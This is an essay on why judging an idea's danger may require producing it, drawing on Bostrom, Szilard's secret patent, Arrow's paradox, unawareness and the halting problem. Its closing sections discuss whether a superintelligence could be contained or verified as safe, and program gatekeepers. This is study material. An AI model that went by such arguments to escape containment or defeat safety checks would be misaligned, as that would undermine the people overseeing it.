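# Why judging whether an idea is dangerous can require producing it

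## What is a dangerous idea, and why is it hard to assess?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk that true information, if it spreads, will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The definition covers the design of a thermonuclear weapon, the genetic sequence of a deadly virus and even the ending of a film. People who handle the serious cases, such as journal editors, patent examiners, security agencies and software companies, have to decide what to withhold and from whom. To estimate how dangerous the information is, they usually have someone read it, which gives one more person the dangerous knowledge. If nobody has worked the idea out yet, there is nothing to read, and assessing it may create that knowledge.

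### Data, ideas and attention

Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, catalogued the ways in which true information can do harm. He distinguished data hazards, which come from specific details such as a blueprint or a genetic sequence, from idea hazards, which come from a general idea even without the details. His example of an idea hazard is the idea of using a fission reaction (the splitting of atomic nuclei) to make a bomb, which may be all the guidance a suitably prepared developer needs to figure out the rest. Bostrom adds that the "mere demonstration" that a nuclear bomb is possible can make it more likely that someone else will try to build one and succeed. Feasibility news is the fact that something can be done, without the method.

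An attention hazard is a risk that someone creates by pointing to an idea or fact that is already public. Bostrom argues that an adversary must search through a vast number of possible ways to do harm, and can learn where to start from public worry about one class of weapon. The better defenders are at identifying their worst weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions are to an attacker.

The type of hazard affects how hard it is to assess. A reviewer can know that a file contains a weapon design without opening it. But an idea hazard may fit into one sentence, and then any description good enough to judge it by would have to state the idea itself.

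Convergence Analysis, a research group, points out in an explanatory post that the definition refers to "risk", so a paper on a plausibly dangerous technology can be an information hazard even if the technology turns out to be safe. Where nobody has a specific reason to expect harm, the group suggests the weaker label "potential information hazard", since otherwise the term would cover all of biology. It also notes that people often misuse the term by applying it only to knowledge that hurts the person who has it.

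Bostrom's definition also covers only true information. That is reasonable in a catalogue, but it makes the definition hard to apply to a new idea, because the evaluator (whoever judges how dangerous the idea is) often cannot tell whether the idea is true. A recipe for catastrophe is no use to an attacker if it does not work, so rating its danger includes finding out whether it works, which may take more than reading it.

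### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who call dangerous ideas hard to assess may mean any of three things.

People who say that judging an idea can require producing it may mean that the evaluator must learn the idea. This is the everyday version of the problem, and it resembles the economist Kenneth Arrow's paradox that a buyer cannot value information before having it. If a journal receives a finished weapon blueprint, an editor has to look at it to know what it is, but the work is already complete. If the journal rejects most submissions, outsiders learn nothing from one more rejection.

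The claim that judging an idea can require producing it may mean that someone must develop the idea before anyone can judge it. A proposal to test whether a certain reaction sustains itself can be clear on paper and still impossible to rate until somebody runs the test. The person deciding need not learn much. A laboratory could run the test and tell a minister only yes or no, without explaining how the reaction worked. The laboratory would still have learned how it worked, which nobody knew before the test.

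Or they may mean that the verdict reveals the idea. Suppose officials notice that a hostile army is buying all the ore of one metal. They conclude that the metal has some military use and forbid all publication about it, though they don't know what the use is and have run no experiments. A third country that reads the ban now knows which metal to study. Bostrom writes more generally that an adversary who discovers an attempt to conceal an idea may infer that it is valuable and invest more in exploring it.

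Confusing these leads to remedies that don't address the problem. Keeping the evaluator ignorant doesn't prevent the experiment itself from creating knowledge. A reviewer's silence doesn't help if the published decision leads readers straight to the idea.

### The evaluation regress

The need to learn an idea before judging it produces a circle once the originator (the person, team or machine that first has the idea) wants a second opinion. The steps are these:

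1. The originator should show the idea only to people who can safely learn it.
2. Who can safely learn it depends on how dangerous it is. A one-in-a-hundred chance that a reader will leak may be tolerable for a trade secret and intolerable for a means of mass killing.
3. So the originator needs a danger rating before choosing a reader.
4. A rating has to come from someone who has learned the idea.
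5. That someone is a reader too, and by the first step needed clearance, which needed a rating, which needed an earlier reader.

The evaluation regress arises because deciding who may safely learn an idea requires rating its danger, and someone must learn the idea before anyone can rate it. If this argument held as it stands, nobody could ever properly be the first to learn anything.

The regress argument fails because the originator learned the idea by having it and so never needed clearance. No gatekeeper could have withheld the idea earlier, since it did not yet exist. The chain therefore starts with the originator, and the regress is logically finite.

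The remaining problem is practical and, I think, more serious. The first person to rate an idea's danger is someone nobody chose for their judgement.

An idea's originator may overestimate or underestimate its danger. Bostrom thinks scholars are very likely to be biased in favour of their own field, and suggests bringing less prejudiced outsiders into such decisions. But each outsider who looks at the idea itself is another person who might leak it. Bostrom also mentions in passing that someone who gets a good idea will want to share it. And an idea can have several originators who don't know about each other. The regress then stops separately at each of them, and how far the idea spreads depends on the most careless one.

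An idea that nobody has had yet has no originator with whom the regress could end. A funder deciding whether to pay for a search for new dangers would need to rate whatever the search might find, and would have no one to ask. Bostrom concedes that thinking about a field of risk could do more harm than good, though he likes to believe that such work reduces the risk on balance.

### Szilard's secret patent

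The Hungarian-born physicist Leo Szilard went through most of this in the 1930s. In September 1933, newly arrived in London from Germany, he read a newspaper report of a speech in which the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the industrial use of atomic energy as moonshine. Szilard (1968), in *Reminiscences*, recalled realizing as he crossed a street soon afterwards that if some element gave off two neutrons (uncharged particles from the atomic nucleus) whenever it absorbed one, a large enough mass of it could sustain a chain reaction. One event would set off two, two would set off four, and the energy released would double at each step.

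Szilard could judge the danger at once because in 1932 he had read H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free*, in which atomic bombs destroy the world's major cities in a war. So he knew what a chain reaction would mean before he knew which element could produce one, or whether any could.

Szilard filed his first British patent application on the subject in March 1934, and later moved the chain-reaction material into a separate application that he meant to keep secret. At the time, English law allowed a secret patent only if the inventor assigned it to the government, so he had to show the idea to officials in order to keep it from the public.

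In September 1935 Szilard explained his ideas in person to the Director of Radiological Research at the War Office's research department in Woolwich. Coombes (1935), the Director of Artillery, reported on 8 October that the department had considered them carefully and still saw no reason of its own to keep them secret. The Admiralty took the patent in February 1936, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, a reference website, and the text stayed secret until 28 September 1949.

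The War Office's judgment of Szilard's patent may have been reasonable. The historian Alex Wellerstein, who went through the patent on his blog Restricted Data, thinks a sensible reader in 1935 could well have dismissed it. Szilard built his scheme around beryllium and around heavy forms of the neutron that nobody had shown to exist, and Wellerstein thinks it describes neither a bomb nor really a reactor. A commenter who had spent years on the patent's history objected, quoting Szilard's claim that he could produce an explosion above a critical thickness. The quotation is good evidence that Szilard had an explosion in mind, but the device he described would not have worked.

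In Bostrom's terms, the patent held very little data hazard because the important data were wrong. It did hold an idea hazard, but the size of that hazard depended on whether any element behaved as Szilard required, which nobody knew in 1935. The official at Woolwich could not rate the idea reliably, even after learning it from Szilard himself.

To find the missing fact, Szilard had to develop the idea. He wanted to test all 92 known elements and asked the chemist Chaim Weizmann for £2,000, which Weizmann tried and failed to raise. Szilard gave up on beryllium, and later experiments ruled out indium as well. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty suggesting that the patent be withdrawn, since he could not make the process work. Within weeks he heard that the chemist Otto Hahn had discovered fission in uranium, and on 26 January 1939 he sent a telegram cancelling his letter. He now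 considered urgent the same specification he had thought useless five weeks earlier.

On 3 March 1939 Szilard and the physicist Walter Zinn took one afternoon to confirm that uranium gives off neutrons when it splits. The experiment made it much easier to judge how dangerous the idea was, but it was also a step towards building a reactor. According to Physics World's *Leo Szilard*, he was later glad that he had not begun his search in Britain, because doing so might have given Germany the bomb first. Wellerstein is less sure that the search would have got anywhere. He told Grace, in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014), that Szilard was not expecting fission and was better with ideas than with experiments.

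In the same interview, Wellerstein also interpreted the secret patent as a way to seek funding, since filing it guaranteed that security and technical staff would examine the idea closely. In his memoir, Szilard gave preventing publication as his only reason for assigning the patent to the Admiralty. The two motives are compatible, and together they show how someone can use secrecy to promote an idea to the people cleared to see it.

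Other physicists also thought of a neutron chain reaction. Ord (2022) notes in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that the Soviet physicist Lev Landau did so independently of Szilard in 1934. After news of fission spread, Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer all saw the possibility within about a week of one another. Szilard's secrecy may have kept someone from starting a search in the mid-1930s, but it protected almost nothing after January 1939. Physicists then began withholding their fission papers instead, and did so much more systematically in 1940.

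### Who is exposed at each stage

At first, only the person who thinks of an idea is exposed to it, and no rule about access can prevent that. For a short time in 1933, Szilard was the only person who knew his version of the nuclear chain reaction.

The next people to learn an idea are those the originator needs something from. Szilard described his to the physicists G. P. Thomson and Patrick Blackett, hoping to interest them, and to Weizmann, hoping for money. Weizmann consulted the chemist Michael Polanyi. Szilard also told the War Office and the Admiralty because he wanted the idea kept secret. Each of these people had to form a view of the idea in order to respond, though not all of them were formal evaluators, and each could have repeated it. If Szilard had found the money for his survey of the elements, the assistant he planned to hire would have learned the idea too, and would have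 had better information than any of them.

The public can learn a dangerous idea through publication, a leak or someone else who thinks of it independently. For example, Joliot-Curie and his colleagues published on neutrons from uranium in March 1939, so the public learned that a chain reaction might be possible ten years before it could read Szilard's patent. The public can also see signs that something is worth hiding without learning the idea itself.

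By 1949, four years after Hiroshima, publishing the patent would have revealed little, yet the Ministry of Supply still consulted the Admiralty and the US Atomic Energy Commission before agreeing to its release. Perrin (1949), an official in the ministry's atomic energy division, believed that the patent relied on isotopes for which there was no evidence and that it was legally invalid. He told Szilard, the inventor, that they could discuss the reasons properly once the secrecy was lifted. Even in this letter to Szilard, he referred to the invention only vaguely, so that he could send a copy to a third man.

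## Can anyone value information before having it?

Economists encountered the evaluator's problem in the pricing of inventions. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, concluded that a competitive economy would spend too little on research, partly because of a paradox about demand. Buyers do not know what a piece of information is worth to them until they have it, and by then they have acquired it for nothing. For example, a steelmaker cannot sensibly bid for a secret hardening process without seeing it, but no longer needs to bid after seeing it.

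Arrow thought a buyer could still bid based on the average past value of information of the same class. But the same information is worth different amounts to different buyers, so he expected people who bid the average to buy the wrong information.

### From a lost price to a lost secret

An evaluator who rates danger is in much the same position as Arrow's buyer, and cannot give the knowledge back either.

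In Arrow's market, a seller who gives information away loses the payment for it, and so has good reason to be careful about whom to tell. But if a dangerous idea escapes, most of the harm falls on people who had no part in the conversation. An originator who badly wants a second opinion may accept a risk that those people would have refused.

The usual legal remedies also work less well. Arrow noted that the paradox would disappear if sellers kept property rights in the use of their information. Leppälä (2013), in *Arrow's paradox and markets for nonproprietary information*, explains how patents achieve this. A patent removes the inventor's reason for hiding an invention, provided that the patent officer neither uses it nor passes it on, but the invention is no easier to value in advance. Ordinary patents are also published, which is why Szilard wanted a secret one. And a patent will not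 deter someone who means to build a weapon.

Confidentiality agreements are weak even in commerce. They let a seller sue over unauthorized use, but Anton and Yao (2008) observe in *Attracting skeptical buyers* that sellers often waive this right so that doubtful buyers will hear them out. A court can make a firm pay for using a stolen recipe but cannot make its engineers forget it. Some researchers hope that a machine evaluator could forget one. Damages also cannot help people whom a weapon has already killed.

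*Reselling Information* (Ali, Chen-Zion and Lillethun, 2022) models what happens after a first sale. One seller has information that several buyers want, anyone who buys it can resell it, and nobody can make a binding promise not to. If chances to trade come often and people respond only to who holds the information now, its price falls towards zero as soon as one buyer has it, because the remaining buyers can then get it from more than one source. The seller loses revenue, and if the information were a dangerous idea, anyone who wanted it could afford it. The comparison holds only if at least one reader is not conscientious, since a conscientious reader would not want to resell the idea.

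### What an assessment is worth in advance

Arrow's buyer cannot value a particular secret before learning it, but can still calculate the expected value of learning it. This is how much better the buyer expects to do by deciding after learning the information than by deciding now. Without knowing the actual finding, the buyer can list the possible findings, choose the best action for each, and average the payoffs, weighted by the probability of each finding. The expected value of the information is that average minus the expected payoff of the best action available without it.

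Suppose a project will bring 20 units of benefit but has a 5% chance of producing a result that does 1,000 units of harm. A perfect assessment would reveal in advance whether the result is dangerous, so the decision-maker could go ahead only if it was safe.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the project | | 0 |
| Pursue it without assessment | 20 − 0.05 × 1,000 | −30 |
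| Assess it perfectly, with no leak | 0.95 × 20 | 19 |
| Assess it perfectly, with leak probability q | 19 − 0.05 × 1,000 × q | 19 − 50q |

Without an assessment, the best choice is to drop the project, so the assessment is worth 19. The last row covers an assessment that creates the dangerous result to detect it. In the 5% of cases where there is a dangerous result to find, the assessment produces it, and it leaks with probability q. The assessment is worth doing only if the expected loss from a leak, 50q, is less than 19, which means q must be below 0.38.

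In the standard theory, free information never has negative value for a lone decision-maker, who can always ignore it. But an assessment of whether an idea is dangerous can have negative value, because it can produce the idea, which will still exist if the decision-maker ignores the report.

The 38% limit depends on the size of the harm. If the dangerous result would cause a loss of 100,000, the limit falls to 0.38%. More readers also make the limit easier to exceed. If each reader independently has a 5% chance of leaking the original result, the chance of at least one leak is just under 38% with nine readers and about 40% with ten. The limit also depends on the quality of the assessment. If an assessor misses one danger in five and raises no false alarms, the losses from missed dangers reduce the value of a leak-free assessment to 9.2 and the limit on q to 0.23.

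The limit also depends on what would happen without the assessment. If the chance of a dangerous result is 1% instead of 5%, pursuing the project blind is worth 10, so people will pursue it and any dangerous result will come out anyway. Assessing first is worth 19.8 − 10q, which is better than 10 unless the leak probability q is above 98%. An assessment that creates the hazard is therefore much easier to justify for work that would otherwise go ahead than for work that would otherwise stop.

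### Judging the description and the source

Leppälä thinks that Arrow found a real problem but misunderstood its nature. People buy news, weather forecasts and financial information every day without seeing them first, and often without any property right to protect the seller. This works because one can usually describe information without giving it away. A traveller knows what it would be worth to learn the time of the last train. Leppälä argues that if Arrow's paradox always held, nobody could ask a question without already knowing the answer.

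He divides the value of undisclosed information into relevance, capability and reliability. Relevance is what the fact would be worth to the buyer, who can often know this beforehand. Capability is the chance that the seller's belief is true, and reliability is the chance that the seller will honestly disclose it after taking the money. A buyer should pay at most the product of the three. If a fact is worth 100 and the seller is 60% likely to have it right and 90% likely to disclose it, the buyer should pay no more than 54.

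An evaluator of hazards can use the first two terms. Relevance becomes severity, the harm the idea would do if it worked, and capability is the chance that it works. In the example above, a severity of 1,000 and a capability of 5% give an expected harm of 50, which the evaluator can calculate without reading any of the work. That estimate is enough to refuse the project, but it does not separate the 95% of cases that are safe from the 5% that are dangerous, and the whole value of the assessment, the 19, came from separating them. With Leppälä's method, as with Arrow's average, an evaluator values a class of ideas without judging the particular idea.

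Capability is also harder to judge from outside when the idea is dangerous. The War Office could have seen in 1935 that an atomic explosive would matter enormously, but it had no good way to tell whether Szilard could make one. Leppälä suggests that buyers look at a seller's education, reputation or visible spending on research. An evaluator can check education safely. But spending indicates capability because it pays for the work, so an originator who has spent enough to convince an evaluator that a weapon works may already have paid for a working one.

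A buyer wants a reliable seller to disclose information, whereas the public wants a reliable evaluator to keep a dangerous idea secret. In one of Leppälä's models, a firm that has bought a production secret never honestly resells it to a rival, because it would lose its advantage, while the research company that discovered the secret sells it to every firm in the industry. Like the first firm, people may well keep a dangerous idea secret because they intend to use it.

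Leppälä concedes that his reply fails for certain business ideas and screenplays, which are hard to describe without giving the central idea away. He treats these as special cases, which they may be in commerce. But nearly all idea hazards have the same problem, so his reply works best for data hazards.

### Showing part of the idea

A seller can also reveal part of an idea and let buyers infer the value of the rest. *The Sale of Ideas* (Anton and Yao, 2002) examines when buyers should believe such a seller. In its model, two rival firms are trying to develop the same product. The seller has know-how that would raise a firm's chance of success, and only the seller knows by how much. The seller shows some of it to both firms, which can use it freely. Each firm then offers the seller a contract. The contract pays the seller if that firm alone succeeds, and the seller forfeits a bond if the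 firm earns nothing. The seller accepts one contract and gives that firm the rest of the know-how.

The bond makes the partial disclosure believable. A seller who has already shown everything, and pretends to be holding something back, would lose the bond too often for the pretence to pay. Anton and Yao (2005), in *Markets for Partially Contractible Knowledge*, derive how much a seller has to show. Without any legally protected know-how, their formula reduces to

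r = L/V + (1 − L/(aV)) × t

Here t is a firm's chance of success with all of the seller's know-how, a is its chance with none, and r is its chance with only the part the seller shows. V is the profit from being the only firm to succeed, and L is the bond. Suppose a is 20%, t is 60%, V is 100 and L is 10. The seller then shows enough to raise a firm's chance from 20% to 40%, and earns 20 on average for the rest. With a bond of 2, the seller has to show enough to reach 56% and earns 4, and with no bond, the seller has to show everything and earns nothing.

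This is a poor model for an originator who wants to convince an evaluator that an idea is dangerous. By the formula, sellers with more to reveal also have to show more. With the bond at 10, a seller whose know-how would take a firm to 80% has to show enough to take it to 50%. The most dangerous ideas would therefore need the largest disclosures. In the market, the seller loses money on whatever firms take for free, and so shows no more than necessary. The harm from a partly disclosed weapon would fall on outsiders, so its originator would have less reason to hold back. The contract also needs an outcome that both sides can observe, such as profit, and the outcome that would prove an originator right about a weapon is somebody using it.

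A bond might work better for backing a claim that an idea is safe than a claim that it is dangerous. A company that stands to lose money if its publication causes harm has a reason to check first. But it cannot lose more than it owns, so a bond gives little protection against the largest harms.

Anton and Yao also describe an earlier scheme of theirs, which they call the blackmail model, for sellers with almost no money. The seller reveals the whole idea to one firm, which then pays to stop the seller from telling its competitor. This solves the valuation problem, but only because the seller can credibly threaten to tell someone else, and that threat would be dangerous if the idea were a weapon. An evaluator would prefer proof of the claim without any disclosure, which zero-knowledge proofs provide for some mathematical statements.

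### Outcomes that are not on the list

The 5% in the worked example was the chance of a result that somebody had already thought of. If nobody had thought of it, the project would still be worth −30, but it would look like a certain gain of 20. An assessment would seem worthless, because no finding anyone had thought of could change the decision.

Economists call this unawareness and distinguish it from ordinary ignorance. *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) gives the example of someone having a house built who doesn't foresee that city regulations will forbid the driveway he wants. If he knew such regulations existed but hadn't read them, he could guess at the odds and decide whether to pay a lawyer, but he doesn't know there is anything to look up. The paper also describes a doctor fifty years earlier as unaware of AIDS in this sense.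 If asked what AIDS was, she would have known that she didn't know, but the possibility of such a disease had not occurred to her.

In the standard model of uncertainty, the analyst lists every state the world might be in, and a person knows a fact if it holds in every state that the person considers possible. Dekel and his co-authors proved that this model has no room for unawareness, given some modest assumptions. They assume that someone who is unaware of a possibility does not know that it is true, and does not know that he doesn't know. He cannot know that he is unaware of that particular possibility, and he is also unaware of being unaware of it. For the man with the driveway, the proof goes like this:

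1. He is unaware of the regulation, so he is also unaware of his own unawareness.
2. It follows that he does not know that he doesn't know about his unawareness.
3. But nobody can ever know of being unaware of a particular thing. "He doesn't know about his unawareness" is therefore true in every state.
4. In the standard model, people know whatever is true in every state. So he does know that he doesn't know about it, which contradicts step 2.

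The proof rules out one kind of model, but economists have built others. Dekel and colleagues sketch one in which the person's own list of states is less complete than the analyst's. *Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) develops a general model for several people. These models let an economist describe what someone else has overlooked, but that person still cannot include it in a calculation.

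Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, studied how people should revise their old probabilities after discovering something new. They separate discoveries of new consequences, new actions and new links between the two. Syphilis was a new consequence of sex for Europeans after Columbus. The nuclear chain reaction was a new action, a previously unknown way to produce explosions and electricity, which people already knew about. Their example of a new link comes from the French attempt to build the Panama Canal, when doctors stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. The doctors knew about yellow fever, but not that the water in the bowls bred the mosquitoes that carried it.

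The chain reaction is the most encouraging of these cases for an evaluator, because H. G. Wells described the harm before anyone knew the method. People who work on catastrophes can often describe the worst outcomes, and so estimate their severity, without knowing which research might cause them. Their probability is much harder to estimate, because it depends on methods nobody has thought of yet.

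Karni and Vierø's rule is that a discovery should leave the relative likelihood of the old possibilities unchanged. If the evaluator in the worked example discovers a third possible result and gives it a 10% chance, the old 95% and 5% shrink to 85.5% and 4.5%, so the safe result is still nineteen times as likely as the original danger. Karni and Vierø acknowledge that their theory does not predict the probability of new events, such as the 10% here, and reply that ordinary probability theory does not supply people's starting probabilities either. That is a fair defence of the theory, but it doesn't help an evaluator who needs the number before the discovery.

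Grant and Quiggin (2012) argue in *Inductive reasoning about unawareness* that a real person can find inductive support for the belief that there are propositions he is unaware of, although a player in a standard logical model cannot hold that belief. For example, someone whose field has produced a nasty surprise every decade can reasonably expect another. An evaluator could add "something else" to the list and estimate its probability from the field's record. This method uses Arrow's average again and has the same weakness. For a rare catastrophe, there may also be no record to average.

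If the evaluator leaves that line out, even a flawless assessment can make the decision worse. Galanis (2015) showed in *The value of information under unawareness* that information can have negative value for someone who has the right probabilities for every event he is aware of. Suppose that the project also carries a danger that nobody has listed, with an expected loss of 40. Without an assessment, the decision-maker drops the project because of the listed danger. A perfect test for the listed danger rules it out 95 times in 100, and the decision-maker then goes ahead with a project worth 20 − 40 = −20.

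In *The value of information and the value of awareness*, Quiggin (2016) defined a value of awareness alongside the value of information and proved that the two add up to a constant, so when one is larger the other is smaller. In the original example, someone who has not thought of the dangerous result pursues the project, which has a true value of −30. Becoming aware of the possibility is worth 30, because that person then drops the project, and a perfect assessment adds another 19. The larger gain comes from thinking of the danger, which has to happen before anyone can assess it. With a data hazard, thinking of the danger may reveal little, since a person can think of a deadly virus without knowing its sequence. But someone who thinks of the danger in an idea hazard may already have had the dangerous idea.

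## Can the results of research be predicted without doing it?

An evaluator can predict some research findings, and so can assess some projects without carrying them out, but prediction has limits. The philosopher Karl Popper wrote in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that "we cannot know today what we shall only know tomorrow". Mathematicians have also proved that no general method can predict what computer programs will do.

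### Popper's argument and MacIntyre's wheel

Popper was attacking historicism, his name for theories that claim to predict the course of history, such as Marxism. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, sets out the argument. The growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and nobody can predict the growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods. Nobody can therefore predict the course of history, so there can be no theoretical history comparable to theoretical physics, and historicism fails. McDonough gives the example of Thomas Malthus, who wrongly forecast mass starvation because he could not foresee what people would learn about producing food.

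Only the second step matters for assessing research. Popper found it convincing in itself but admitted that this was not a logical proof. His sentence about tomorrow is true because the word "only" limits it to things that nobody can know sooner, but it gives no way to identify those things. The start time of the next solar eclipse is not one of them, because astronomers already know it.

Popper also argued formally that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results, a conclusion that the blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes from the preface. To do so, the predictor would have to finish a piece of work before finishing it. But one person can often predict another's results, as a physics teacher does when pupils repeat a standard experiment. An evaluator might likewise predict what a less advanced laboratory will discover, though usually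 because someone has already made the discovery and the evaluator knows about it.

Alasdair MacIntyre applied the argument to inventions in chapter 8 of *After Virtue* (1981). He imagined someone in the Stone Age predicting that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. A listener asks what a wheel is. The forecaster describes a rim, a hub and spokes, and then realizes that nobody is going to invent the wheel, because he has just done so. The argument needs three premises:

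1. To predict an invention in detail, one must describe it.
2. To describe something radically new, one must work out the concept of it.
3. Working out the concept is the essential part of inventing it.

The third premise is true of the wheel but not of every invention. An article in Mises Wire, an economics magazine, gives the example of television, which people foresaw before they could build it. Similarly, most of the work still lay ahead when Szilard thought of the chain reaction. MacIntyre's argument therefore applies much better to idea hazards, where the concept is most of the secret, than to data hazards.

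The first premise applies only to predictions "in detail". Someone who says that mathematicians will probably find a faster way to factor large numbers within ten years predicts a kind of result and its rough likelihood without revealing a method. Popper also accepted limited forecasts. According to McDonough, he thought an economic theory could predict what would happen under certain precise conditions.

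Planned experiments are even easier to predict, because the experimenter can usually describe every expected outcome beforehand. When Szilard and Zinn tested uranium in March 1939, they knew that it would either give off neutrons or not. They didn't know which, but Popper's and MacIntyre's argument doesn't rule out assigning a probability to each outcome. The argument does apply to outcomes that nobody has conceived of, which is the problem of unawareness.

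A forecaster can always gain confidence by predicting in less detail. For example, some virologist will almost certainly publish something next year, but that forecast is too vague to be useful. An evaluator needs only enough detail to separate dangerous results from safe ones. Depending on the project, that can range from very little to nearly the whole idea.

### Programs that no general method can predict

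Popper and MacIntyre wrote about ideas that the forecaster does not have. Computability theory, the study of what step-by-step procedures can do, also limits what a forecaster can predict even with the full text of a program and its input.

The halting problem is to decide whether a given program, run on a given input, will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this correctly in every case. A modern version of the proof goes like this:

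1. Suppose that somebody has written a checker that always gives the right answer in finite time.
2. Use it to build a new program, Contrary. Contrary takes the code of any program and runs the checker to find out whether that program would halt if it received its own code as input.
3. If the checker's answer is "halts", Contrary goes into an endless loop. If the answer is "runs forever", Contrary stops.
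4. Now give Contrary its own code. If the checker's answer is "halts", Contrary runs forever, and if the answer is "runs forever", Contrary halts. The checker is wrong either way, so it cannot exist.

A type of question is undecidable if no single procedure gives the right answer in every case, though many cases can still be answered. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) explains that any procedure for answering such a question about programs fails on infinitely many of them, by giving a wrong answer or none, but may be right about others.

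The mathematician Henry Gordon Rice extended the result in 1953, proving that every property of what programs compute is undecidable if some programs have it and others lack it. Rice's theorem does not cover properties of a program's text. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, gives the example of whether a machine's description has at most 100 states, which anyone can check by counting them.

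Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, describes a gatekeeper who must decide whether to let programs run, where the one forbidden act is opening a safe. One short program goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It is harmless if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians had not settled when Pérez-Acle wrote in November 2026. The gatekeeper can therefore read every line of the program and still not know whether it will open the safe. Running it for any practical length of time would be uninformative, because mathematicians already knew of no counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸.

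### Is a research project a program?

Some research really is a program. A mathematician could have a computer list every possible proof in order of length and stop when it reaches a proof of a particular statement. Whether the search will ever succeed is a halting question. To apply the theorems to other kinds of research, one has to make assumptions that are mostly false:

- The plan determines every step, given the results so far. Real researchers have new ideas, quarrel and change direction.
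- The evaluator has the complete input. In the halting problem nothing is missing except the working-out, but most research depends on facts about nature that nobody has measured, as Szilard's patent did.
- The work may continue forever. Grants run out after a few years.
- Danger is a definite event. Pérez-Acle acknowledges that his forbidden operation is a specified event and not a model of harm. The danger of a research result depends on who learns it and what they can do with it.
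- The evaluator must be right about every possible project, including any that somebody designed to defeat the evaluation.

Research is harder to predict than a program in that its results can depend on facts nobody has measured. It is easier to predict in that projects have deadlines and the laws of nature aren't designed to defeat a review panel's predictions, although an applicant may write a misleading proposal. A funder therefore cannot use the theorems to determine whether the outcome of a particular project is predictable.

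### The harming problem

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) used these theorems to argue that nobody could reliably contain a superintelligence, a hypothetical machine far more intelligent than any person. They imagined experts keeping such a machine in perfect isolation while deciding whether to let it out. The experts would have to determine whether a program R, acting on information D about the world, will harm people. The paper calls this the harming problem.

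The proof takes any program T and builds a second program that first runs T in isolation and then runs a routine that harms people. The second program is harmful if and only if T halts. A reliable test for harm would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. To apply this to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the machine can simulate any program on any input and that its programming language includes at least one harmful operation.

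They also write that any solution to the harming problem must simulate the program, since working out whether it is harmful must not itself harm anyone. This would mean that judging a program always requires running it somewhere, but the claim does not follow from the proof and is false for many programs. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, gives a simple counterexample, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes. A programmer can see what it will do by reading it.

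The Cambridge group's main objection is that the theorem concerns a method for all programs, while engineers work with particular ones. Likewise, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement. Engineers can also choose to write programs that are easy to predict, and need not build an AI that runs arbitrary subroutines. In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020), who doubts that anyone could contain a powerful AI, similarly says that the proof works only for arbitrary programs.

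Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this. They accept that formal verification, the mathematical checking of software, works for restricted classes of programs, such as those that schedule trains, but argue that a machine able to help with epidemics or climate change could not be restricted in that way. Their argument depends on treating the ability to run any program as a tendency to do so. They themselves cite Turing's observation that a person with paper, pencil and rubber can in effect carry out any computation. But people are fairly predictable, because they choose their calculations for a reason. CSER concedes that complex software may be very hard to predict in practice, which is a more serious worry than the theorem.

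The paper also illustrates the difficulty with busy beavers. A busy beaver is a simple machine that starts on a blank tape and leaves more symbols on it before halting than any other machine with the same number of internal states. When Alfonseca and colleagues wrote, nobody knew for certain which five-state machine was the busy beaver. The best one known, from 1989, halted after 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 others seemed to run forever, but nobody had proved it. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, completed a proof that they do, which confirmed that the 1989 machine is the busy beaver.

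Reasoning showed that those 40 machines never stop, which running them for any length of time could not have shown. No single method works for every number of states, and methods have to become more complex without limit as the number grows, but the collaboration needed the answer only for five states.

Melo and colleagues proposed in 2025 to avoid the problem by restricting AI systems to finite designs that always halt. Gumbau Mezquita defends a version of the pessimistic view against them. He agrees that the safety of one fixed finite system is decidable, though the calculation may be impossibly long, but replies that no procedure can decide it for all finite systems. He also proves that no algorithm can tell in general whether a system that is safe now will still be safe after it next modifies itself. Research projects modify themselves too, whenever a surprising result changes the plan,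 so an approval at the start may not cover what the team does in its third year. But this result also concerns all possible modifications, and a reviewer can still examine a particular change when the team proposes it.

### Tests with a limited promise

An evaluator who cannot have a perfect test may settle for one that errs in only one direction. Running a program is such a test. If the program opens the safe, that proves it is dangerous, but a run in which the safe stays shut proves little. One of Pérez-Acle's test programs was built to open the safe as soon as it found a square number of at least one million. It did nothing suspicious for 1,000 steps and opened the safe on the next.

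A gatekeeper can also admit only programs that it can prove harmless. The eBPF verifier, which checks small programs before they run inside the core of an operating system, does this and rejects some harmless programs. Pérez-Acle shows that this is unavoidable. For any checkable method of approving programs that never approves a dangerous one, he constructs a program that searches for its own approval and opens the safe if it finds it. Approving this program would make it dangerous, so the method never approves it. The program therefore never opens the safe and is harmless. A research funder that adopted a similar policy would also refuse some harmless work.

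For some properties, even a one-sided test cannot catch every case. Pérez-Acle considers whether a program's public output depends on a secret. If one of two runs with different secrets has produced public output and the other has not, the second may have stopped or may only be slow, so the difference does not always prove a leak. Outputs that have matched so far may still differ later.

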